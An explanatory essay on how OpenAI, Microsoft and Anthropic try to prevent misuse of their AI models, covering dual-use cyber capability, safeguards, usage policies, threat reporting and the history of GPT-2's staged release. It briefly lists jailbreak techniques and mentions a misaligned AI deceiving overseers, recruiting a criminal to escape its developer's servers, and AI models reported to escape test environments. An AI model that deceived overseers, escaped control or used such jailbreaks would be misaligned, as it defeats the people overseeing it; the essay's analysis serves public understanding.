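# How OpenAI, Microsoft and other frontier AI developers balance innovation against misuse

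## What counts as misuse of AI, and where can a developer prevent it?

The most capable AI models are general-purpose, so the same model can translate a contract, write software or explain a step in a laboratory protocol. A few companies, often called frontier developers, train these models. One is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and now trains its own models. These companies decide who may use their models, on what terms and with what safeguards. Some users mean to cause harm. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report by OpenAI's investigators on accounts the company had shut down, lists child exploitation, covert influence operations, scams, spam, hacking, and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their citizens or threaten other states.

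### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. AI can also do damage when no user wants it to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, separates these cases by who, if anyone, has bad intent. A hacker who directs a model against critical infrastructure is misusing it. If the system itself knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, for example by giving human overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong, the problem is misalignment. A mistake involves no bad intent. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

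Misuse needs different defences from mistakes and misalignment. Ordinary testing catches many mistakes, but a human adversary looks for what the tests missed and keeps trying new approaches. Fixing misalignment does not prevent misuse either, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too, unless something else stops it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques that do not are possible in principle.

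Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it escape its developer's servers. Their definition also makes misuse depend on the developer's intent. Taken literally, it would mean that if a company knowingly sold a model for political repression, that use would not count as misuse. The simpler definition, deliberate harm by a user, avoids this gap.

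### The same answer can help a defender or an attacker

Some requests are clearly harmful, but many could help either a defender or an attacker. One example, from OpenAI's announcement of a programme for cybersecurity professionals, is "find vulnerabilities in my code." Suppose a model reads the source code of a database program, reports where an overlong input makes the program write into memory it should not touch, and supplies an input that triggers the fault. The program's maintainer needs the location to write a fix and the input to check that the fix works. An attacker needs the same information, plus a target that still runs the unfixed version. The word "my" doesn't establish that the user is the maintainer, since anyone can paste in code that someone else wrote.

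A dual-use capability is one that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and finding software flaws is among the clearest examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large panel of experts, reports that Google's Big Sleep agent helped find a critical memory flaw in a widely used database engine. In the final of a US government contest for automated cyber defence, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted. Both projects were defensive, but attackers could use the same skill to find flaws to exploit.

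OpenAI's rules on cyber abuse forbid dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent. Intent is rarely visible in a request, so a company has to infer it from who is asking, what else the account has done and whether the person has permission to test the system in question. Preventing misuse therefore involves more work on people and accounts than on the wording of any single answer.

### Weights, hosted access and jailbreaks

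How much a company can infer or do about misuse depends on where the model runs. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users send requests through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. When a model is open-weight, anyone can download them. Between the two, some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. An open-weight release is usually less open than an open-source one, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private.

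Users can still manipulate hosted models through their prompts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several examples: writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language that is scarce in the training data, or splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. Someone who wants to start a car without its key might ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires to touch together, and either question could come from a hobbyist.

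Leading models now resist most of the published tricks, but people keep finding new ones. In late 2025 the same panel, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. A developer therefore can't rely on refusals alone to prevent misuse.

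### From training data to a banned account

A developer can start preventing misuse when it collects the text, images and code used to train a model, by leaving some material out. A model trained without virology papers is less able to help with dangerous work on viruses. But filtering is hard because the datasets are enormous and in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on the context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better for removing broad fields of knowledge than for removing narrow behaviours, so it also removes useful parts of a field.

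After the main training run, developers train the model further to behave as they want. People rate the model's answers, and the training rewards the ones they rate highly, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also write their own jailbreaks and train the model to withstand them. But they need examples of an attack before they can train against it, so attackers tend to move first.

The developer must then decide whether to release the model. Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach. Testers first try the model without safeguards on tasks that stand in for real harm. If it cannot do them, the company can argue that no special protection is necessary. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards, and a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, tries to get past them. Microsoft follows a similar sequence. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*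 (2025) commits the company to extra review for models it rates as high or critical risk in certain areas. Two of these are a model's ability to give significant "uplift" to someone who wants to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to mount a destructive cyberattack. Uplift means how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. If Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it promises to pause.

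Developers can still change a model in response to tests done before release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's flagship model rarely refused the requests in one of the group's biological tests when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters around the model. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them before the public release on November 17, 2026.

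A company can offer one set of abilities to the public and another to vetted users. When deciding who can use its most capable cybersecurity tools, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, and it is widening access to the model among defenders it trusts.

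Once people are using the model, the company can check inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise suspicious content. Reviewers can also look for patterns across an account, which gives them some chance of spotting a task that a user has split across conversations. When the company finds abuse, it can suspend the account, tighten a filter or correct the model for all users at once. Suspension can work even against some malware. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts a hosted AI service while it runs, to generate code that evades antivirus software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the provider can disrupt such malware by cutting off the attacker's account.

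**Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how the model is used.** Whoever downloads the file decides who uses that copy, and the developer cannot see requests, ban accounts or make anyone install a correction. Websites that host models can take down a listing, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies on other people's machines. The published model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone with the skill can train them away. The most lasting protection is to remove harmful material from the training data, which can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

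Theft of a model's weights would have much the same result as publishing them, so all the later controls depend on keeping the weights secure. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

### Where OpenAI and Microsoft stand

OpenAI trains its models and sells them directly through ChatGPT and its API, so it can act against misuse of these products at every stage, from selecting training data to banning accounts. In August 2025 it also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. For those models it gave up the later controls, such as account bans.

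Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. PPC Land recounts that OpenAI's computing ran on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, while Microsoft gained exclusive commercial access to OpenAI's API. The two companies have loosened that arrangement several times, most recently on April 27, 2026. Under the terms published by Microsoft (2026), Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

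The change was less abrupt than it sounds, since OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI also remained important to Microsoft, bringing it $10 billion, about 11% of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft thus earns money when OpenAI's models sell widely, even if other companies sell them.

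The main effect on misuse prevention is that customers can now get the same models from more sellers, including OpenAI, Azure and rival clouds. Somebody has to check customers and watch for abuse at each seller, but none of the published terms assigns that work. A user banned by one seller could try another unless the sellers share what they know, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes information sharing among developers, cloud providers and hosting platforms as limited.

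Microsoft also develops its own models. In June 2026 it launched seven under the name MAI, which it trained from scratch. Suleyman (2026) stressed in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that it did so without copying the abilities of other companies' models from their outputs. Seven more followed in November. One of them, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of cybersecurity skill at less than 2% of the cost per task, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Such a low cost would help a small company check a lot of old code, but it would also help a criminal who got access to the model.

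What Microsoft can do about misuse depends on whose model it is selling. It can act at every stage with MAI models. OpenAI's models on Azure are already trained when Microsoft gets them, so its main influence is over how its own customers access and use them. The same is true of other firms' models hosted on Azure and of products Microsoft builds on another company's work. For example, Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that Microsoft's Decision-1.1 model is based on Google's Gemma 4. Google had therefore already chosen the original training data.

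Finally, Microsoft has a large business selling protection against attacks. 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026) describes one of its newer products, Perception, in which AI agents simulate attacks and repair the weaknesses they find. The security business gives Microsoft a commercial reason to provide defenders with strong cyber tools, and its customers suffer if attackers get equally good ones.

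### What restriction and release each cost

Every control described above also affects people who mean no harm. A model that refuses all questions about hacking is less useful to someone defending a hospital's network. Account bans can interrupt legitimate safety research. Vetting favours applicants with an employer and a professional record, and probably disadvantages volunteers who maintain free software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and so weaken security.

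But releasing a model also helps attackers, even when the release comes with conditions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its programme for vetted security workers, acknowledges that identity checks will not stop all misuse. With open weights, an attacker can run the model offline, where no provider can monitor its use. One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. This is a sensible test for a single release, but many small increases in risk can still add up to a large one.

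Companies often compromise between releasing a model fully and restricting it. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but keep its strongest cyber tools for a limited group of testers. Defenders outside that group would not have those tools, and attackers with ordinary accounts could still try to misuse the rest of the model.

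## What responsibility do OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers accept?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power." The word "enabling" extends the promise to misuse by customers as well as harm the company does directly.

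The promise is hard to enforce. A beneficiary can take a dishonest trustee to court, but the Charter names nobody who can act for humanity against OpenAI. It also sets no standard for how much misuse the company must prevent. OpenAI did expect to need a lot of money, and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

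OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have since published more detailed statements. The companies promise to try to prevent some misuse themselves. For much of the rest, they promise only to detect or report it, or they assign the job of preventing it to customers, other companies and governments.

### How OpenAI wants its models to treat harmful requests

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave, including when they should refuse. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI's goals are to keep releasing models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). Protecting the company often helps prevent harm, since a scandal over misuse hurts OpenAI too. But a scam that nobody can trace to ChatGPT costs its victims money without hurting OpenAI's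 reputation.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, introduced a version of the spec organised around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization means that a model should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. OpenAI calls a different value, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach.

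These two values agree for most users but conflict when the user means harm, because a model that better understands a fraudster's aims is also more useful to the fraudster. OpenAI addresses this conflict with a chain of command. The company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

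OpenAI's rewrite of its Model Spec changed less about misuse than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged. Harmful instructions from users and developers are still on the list of risks. But Mowshowitz objected to a change in the purpose of the highest-level rules, which no user or developer can override. The new text puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law.

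In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This is a reasonable worry about a company with so many users. But OpenAI's approach means that when a harmful request is not covered by the firm boundaries, preventing harm depends more on the people involved, including those at OpenAI who monitor for abuse.

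Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz describes its constitution for Claude as emphasising character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec consists of rules of action. Rules make it easier for an outsider to check whether a particular answer was acceptable. The Spec is still a statement of aims, since OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

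### Rules for users and reviews of products

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 20, contains the most specific list of what the company counts as misuse. OpenAI forbids people to use its services for weapons development, malicious cyber activity, fraud, election interference and the sexual exploitation of children, as well as for real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. So the company does make some broad moral judgements, although in its contract with the user.

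Nearly all of these rules place obligations on the user. OpenAI itself commits to monitoring use, enforcing the rules, giving developers moderation tools and providing a way to report misuse. It may cut off access for people who break the rules, and they can appeal. It does not promise that attempts at forbidden uses will fail.

OpenAI once did more to check developers' applications before they launched. The policy's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not use its models to build tweet generators. By March 2022 it had a process called App Review. That October it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on November 9, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. These changes made it far easier to build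 a business on OpenAI's models, but they also allowed a harmful application to reach the public before anyone at OpenAI had looked at it.

OpenAI has since brought back advance approval for some users. Under its November 2026 policies, customers need approval for national security, law enforcement or intelligence uses, and so do intermediaries that give others direct access to its models. The rule on intermediaries could help with users who move to another seller after one bans them. Its reach is uncertain because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) leaves existing agreements in force.

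Microsoft's commitments are mostly about its internal procedures. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules it first wrote in 2019. A Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft makes, including custom systems for particular customers. A new Deployer Chapter gives Microsoft duties when it uses AI applications built by other companies.

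The Standard has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and extra ones for particular situations, such as frontier models or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps). Microsoft can therefore tighten the rules for one kind of risk without rewriting everything. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives cyber capability as an example. The company applies some of its strictest measures to the systems with the greatest cyber capabilities, aiming to ensure that advances in AI favour defenders.

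Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. These numbers are substantial, but they measure effort, not how many products Microsoft changed or dropped because of the reviews or how much misuse the changes prevented.

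### Detecting misuse and telling others about it

Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that it believes it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services." The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, scams and biological misuse.

Disclosure after an attack shows other developers and potential victims what to look for. It also gives outsiders some evidence of how well a company's safeguards work. By publishing such a report, a company admits that people had at least some success misusing its product, which is a reason to take its commitment to disclosure seriously.

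The duty still leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. The company shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate," and *Threat Intelligence*, its page on how its investigators work, promises to share lessons "when relevant." Anthropic decides what is appropriate and relevant. It also chooses which cases to publish, and it acknowledges that these are the most notable and novel rather than typical, so readers can't use them to work out how common misuse is.

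In the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's threat report, Nimmo and colleagues connected their work to the company's mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity, which they took to include preventing authoritarian governments from using AI to amass power. They added that OpenAI is "only one part" of the world of AI. This limits what the company can know. After describing a set of suspected fake job applicants, for example, the investigators wrote that they could not independently assess whether the scheme had succeeded. That would have required information from others, presumably including the employers.

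By the February 25, 2026 edition, OpenAI's stated purpose had become more practical. OpenAI introduced that edition by noting that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models for different parts of an operation. It publishes what it learns so that the industry and wider society can better spot and avoid such threats, and it relies on them to act on that information.

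Microsoft's security business lets it do more beyond its own AI accounts. In 2025, the company wrote incident response playbooks for 13 topics, and its Digital Crimes Unit worked with international law enforcement to dismantle a technical-support fraud network that used AI against older adults. Microsoft also helped deliver fraud-prevention messages to older people. An AI developer without a comparable security operation would find it harder to help the victims of a scam after banning the scammer.

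### What the companies leave to everyone else

Much of the remaining responsibility goes to customers. OpenAI's policies call responsible use "a shared priority," but its service terms are stricter. They make people who build their own versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, "solely responsible" for what they upload, the actions they set up and the output based on them. This settles responsibility between OpenAI and the builder, but it cannot by itself settle what either owes to a third person who gets hurt.

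Microsoft describes customers' duties in more detail. In its code of conduct for AI services, Microsoft requires customers to detect fraudulent behaviour, both when people create accounts and later, and to put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs. In separate guidance on AI risks, Microsoft tells them they "must take proactive steps to mitigate misuse." The company calls governance a shared responsibility across the AI value chain, meaning all the firms between the maker of a model and its final user.

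Suppose a small travel agency builds a booking assistant on Azure with an OpenAI model, and a fraudster uses the assistant to write fake invoices. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some requests for fraud, and Microsoft supplied the platform and the rules for using it, but the agency is supposed to notice that the account is fraudulent. This makes sense because the agency knows what its real customers look like and OpenAI does not. But the agency may have no security staff, while Microsoft and OpenAI have whole teams. Microsoft offers its customers training and tools for testing and monitoring AI, though someone at the agency still has to use them.

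The companies have also asked the rest of society for help. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that attacks using AI will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. Crellin (2026) reported on the letter on August 27 in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, amid concern about AI models that had escaped their test environments and breached several organisations. Nearly 130 organisations signed the letter, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*.

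The signatories propose different work for four groups:

| Group | Main tasks in the letter |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as an urgent leadership priority, fix the riskiest weaknesses, replace or shield systems that are hard to patch |
| Security firms and technology partners | Test defences against the strongest AI, help operators of essential services install tools, share intelligence |
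| Governments | Coordinate responses, fund defence of essential services, expand trusted access programmes, impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide "responsible model access," funding and training, make AI agents traceable, report flaws privately, share threat assessments |

Dividing the work is sensible, because OpenAI can ban ChatGPT accounts but water utilities and hospitals have to patch their own systems. But the developers accepted rather loose obligations. The letter contains no sums of money or deadlines for them, and no promise to delay a model if defenders are not ready. "Responsible model access" could include a delay, but each company can decide whether it does. By contrast, the signatories want every other organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident that takes precedence over nearly everything else.

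### Is wide access a safety measure?

The letter also argues for giving more people powerful AI. Companies and public services already have many old flaws in their software. AI makes it cheaper and quicker to find and fix them, and one verified fix can protect every organisation that runs the same program. Models around the world are becoming more capable, so attackers will get similar abilities even if one company holds back. Defenders therefore have limited time to repair their systems, and withholding AI from them would waste it.

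OpenAI also has a political reason for wide access. In its June 3 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) pledged to resist AI's potential to concentrate power in the hands of a few, which is similar to the promise in its Charter. Limiting the best models to a handful of companies and governments would itself be a danger.

The argument about defenders is strongest for software flaws, because a repair can remove the flaw for good. Even for these flaws, access is not enough. The signatories acknowledge that security teams, particularly those protecting critical infrastructure, have long lacked resources, and that some systems cannot be patched without disrupting essential services. If a model finds fifty flaws in a hospital's network and the hospital has nobody to repair them, the hospital is no safer. This is why the signatories also ask for money and hands-on support.

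Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that attackers can benefit faster than defenders. In one espionage operation, AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until they didn't. Normally a new detection slows attackers down because someone has to rewrite the tool. Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders," but added that attackers can outrun new detections "at least in theory."

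This evidence is one-sided because Anthropic was looking for attackers and its report omits the attacks that AI helped prevent. It still shows that defenders do not automatically have the advantage when both sides have the same tools.

**The argument supports giving access to defenders, not to everyone.** The signatories seem to recognise this, as they want AI to go first to the teams protecting essential services and ask governments to speed up trusted access programmes for vetted users. They also recommend cheaper models for broad checks and frontier models for the hardest problems. In the hacking cases, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not of Fable or Mythos, and it says the safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. This is mild evidence for restricting the strongest abilities. It would be stronger if outsiders could rule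 out that attackers preferred cheaper models or that some misuse went unnoticed.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of misuse. A scam works by deceiving a person, so there is no flaw that a developer can fix once for everybody. AI can help investigators find scammers, as it helped Nimmo and colleagues, who point out that criminals who used AI at every step also exposed more of their work to OpenAI. But OpenAI would not see that work if the criminals ran a downloaded model.

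### Who should define the duty?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic earn money when people use their models, and each wrote its own statements of responsibility. Critics object that a company in this position will tend to choose duties it can afford. Fortune (2026) traced changes in OpenAI's formal mission since 2016 and 2017, when the company described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wanted to help the world build safe AI. Ebrahim, a critic quoted by Fortune, notes that neither the OpenAI foundation's mission nor the company's now explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The Charter still commits OpenAI to safety, but a board probably answers more directly for the formal mission.

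In principles published in April 2026, OpenAI also reserved the right to change its approach. It said it could imagine periods in which it would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience," and promised to be open about when and why its principles change. The Decoder argued in a headline that the principles double as a justification for the company's business decisions. OpenAI's own example suggests otherwise, since giving up some empowerment would presumably mean restricting what customers can do, though the company alone would decide when to do so.

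OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to use its models' outputs to train competing products. OpenAI explains that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real danger. But the rule fits OpenAI's commercial interest more closely than this safety reason, because it applies to rivals even if they add good safeguards of their own, and it doesn't cover unsafe models that don't compete with OpenAI.

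OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" and any attempt to get around its safeguards. The ban is understandable because a researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks much like someone who wants to build one. But it means that independent researchers need permission from OpenAI, which writes and enforces the rules, to test whether its safeguards work.

The main reply is that only the developer sees misuse as it happens and can stop it quickly. When a criminal asks a hosted model for help, the request goes to the company, and police and regulators don't see it. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, using records that outsiders could not have assembled. Companies can also revise their rules quickly. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, more than most legislatures could manage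 in that time.

Developers cannot always see how their models are misused, though. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so their activity would have appeared under an innocent customer's name. When attackers switch between models, each company sees only part of what they are doing. Developers also often see the preparation without learning whether anyone was harmed, as OpenAI's investigators admitted.

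More importantly, the reply justifies giving developers a strong duty to watch for misuse and stop it, but not letting them decide how much misuse is acceptable or whether they have done enough. Banks, similarly, can see their customers' transactions and freeze accounts, but in most countries the law specifies what they must look for and when they must report it.

OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. US law requires online services to make such reports when they learn of the material. For most other misuse, the developer decides whether to tell anyone outside the company.

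## Does openness or secrecy protect better against misuse?

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), an early academic analysis of the subject, treats openness as several separate choices, each a matter of degree. A lab can share or withhold its code, data, scientific findings and safety techniques, as well as information about its goals and what its systems can do. In theory, it could also let the public listen to its meetings. One developer may therefore publish its research while disclosing little of the misuse it finds, and another may report misuse regularly while keeping its models private.

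Five kinds of information matter most for misuse. Research findings help a skilled group build a similar model, while publishing the weights gives people the model itself. Defenders learn what to prepare for from news of what a model can do, but attackers can also get ideas from it. Safety test results let outsiders judge whether the safeguards work, though the details may reveal where they fail. Reports of abuse warn people who might be targeted next.

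A company can be open about some parts of its work and closed about others. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the weights and design secret but published a system card describing the model's risks and safeguards. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but publishes its threat reports. Asking which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, as Krakovna (2016) did in *Clopen AI*, is more useful than asking whether a company is open.

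### From sharing research to selling access

OpenAI (2015) promised at its founding to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, then its co-chair, argued for openness in an interview that Bostrom quotes, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI," so that no small group would have a superpower.

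Less than a month after OpenAI's founding, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, already expected this openness to end. In an email of January 2, 2016, reprinted by Internal Tech Emails, he discussed an article about a "hard takeoff," in which AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to react. He argued that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. It would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that the company did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company.

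VentureBeat reported that Sutskever still thought sharing everything was right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes." Bostrom explains that talented researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that lets them can hire better people. OpenAI's early openness therefore had an idealistic reason and a business reason, which would weaken once the company had something to sell.

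In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released the model in steps over the next nine months. With GPT-3, in June 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access through its API. OpenAI (2020) said that selling access would pay for research and help smaller organisations, few of which could run such large models themselves. It also said that it could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

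OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) went further by also withholding the details of the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications."

These two reasons do not support every omission equally. Withholding the weights directly prevents a criminal from running the model without safeguards. A criminal can do very little with the number of chips OpenAI used in training, but a rival could use that number to plan its own model. So the safety case for hiding it has to rest on the indirect risk that the rival would be less careful or would push everyone to move faster. OpenAI did not explain which reason applied to which detail.

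In an interview with The Verge, reproduced by downes.ca, Sutskever was blunter about why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. According to Fortune (2025), Altman also admitted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. Competition, which had been a reason for secrecy in 2023, had become a reason for openness by the time OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

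### GPT-2, released in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on many topics, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses. The company published a research paper, the smallest version of the model and its text-generation code, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure," a term from computer security, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

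OpenAI staged the release so that it could study each size of the model before releasing the next, and so that everyone else would have time to adapt. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained this in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report by OpenAI staff and outside partners. The table shows the four steps. A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and their number is a rough measure of its size. The credibility scores, out of 10, come from a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain.

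| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility of its news stories | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not in the study | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A stronger detector |

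Kreps and McCain had first given the model an easier test, in which a person picked the most readable of its attempts to continue a New York Times article. Readers found the chosen texts from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, statistically similar to the rate for real Times articles.

The scores in the table come from a follow-up in which nobody hand-picked the stories, which is closer to how a spammer would use the model. Each version of the model wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Some suspected fake news, but nobody indicated that a machine might have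 written the story. Readers often excused errors if the story seemed plausible, though one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars.

The difference in credibility between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to release the largest. This argument shows a weakness of judging releases by marginal risk. The new model added little risk beyond the 774-million-parameter version because OpenAI had published that version three months earlier. The bigger jump in credibility came between the second and third sizes, and OpenAI had already released the third when Kreps and McCain reported these scores in October.

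The model's text was harder to detect than the accuracy figures suggest. A simple detector, tested on equal numbers of human and machine texts, was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of the model but only 74% for the largest. A stronger detector reached about 95%, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9%.

Suppose machines write 10,000 of a million posts, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the machine-written and the human-written ones. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be the work of people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990.

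Attackers could also make detection harder by training the model further on their own material. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies did this with texts from four extremist ideologies, and GPT-2 soon produced propaganda in the vocabulary of each. An existing detector, Grover, missed most of it. But Grover rarely labeled human writing as machine-generated, so even if it flagged only one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts, investigators would have reason to look more closely.

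Solaiman and colleagues also looked for real misuse by monitoring forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no malicious code in circulation and no large-scale misuse. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed the interest to press coverage of GPT-2's launch, so announcing that the model was too dangerous to release may have attracted some people interested in misusing it.

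### What the delay achieved

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, who wrote for the research group fast.ai, argued for releasing it in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that another organisation could train a similar model in a month on 80 graphics processors. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but a small research group could not. Withholding the model would therefore do little to stop the most serious attackers, while leaving the people they targeted with fewer tools for identifying and answering disinformation.

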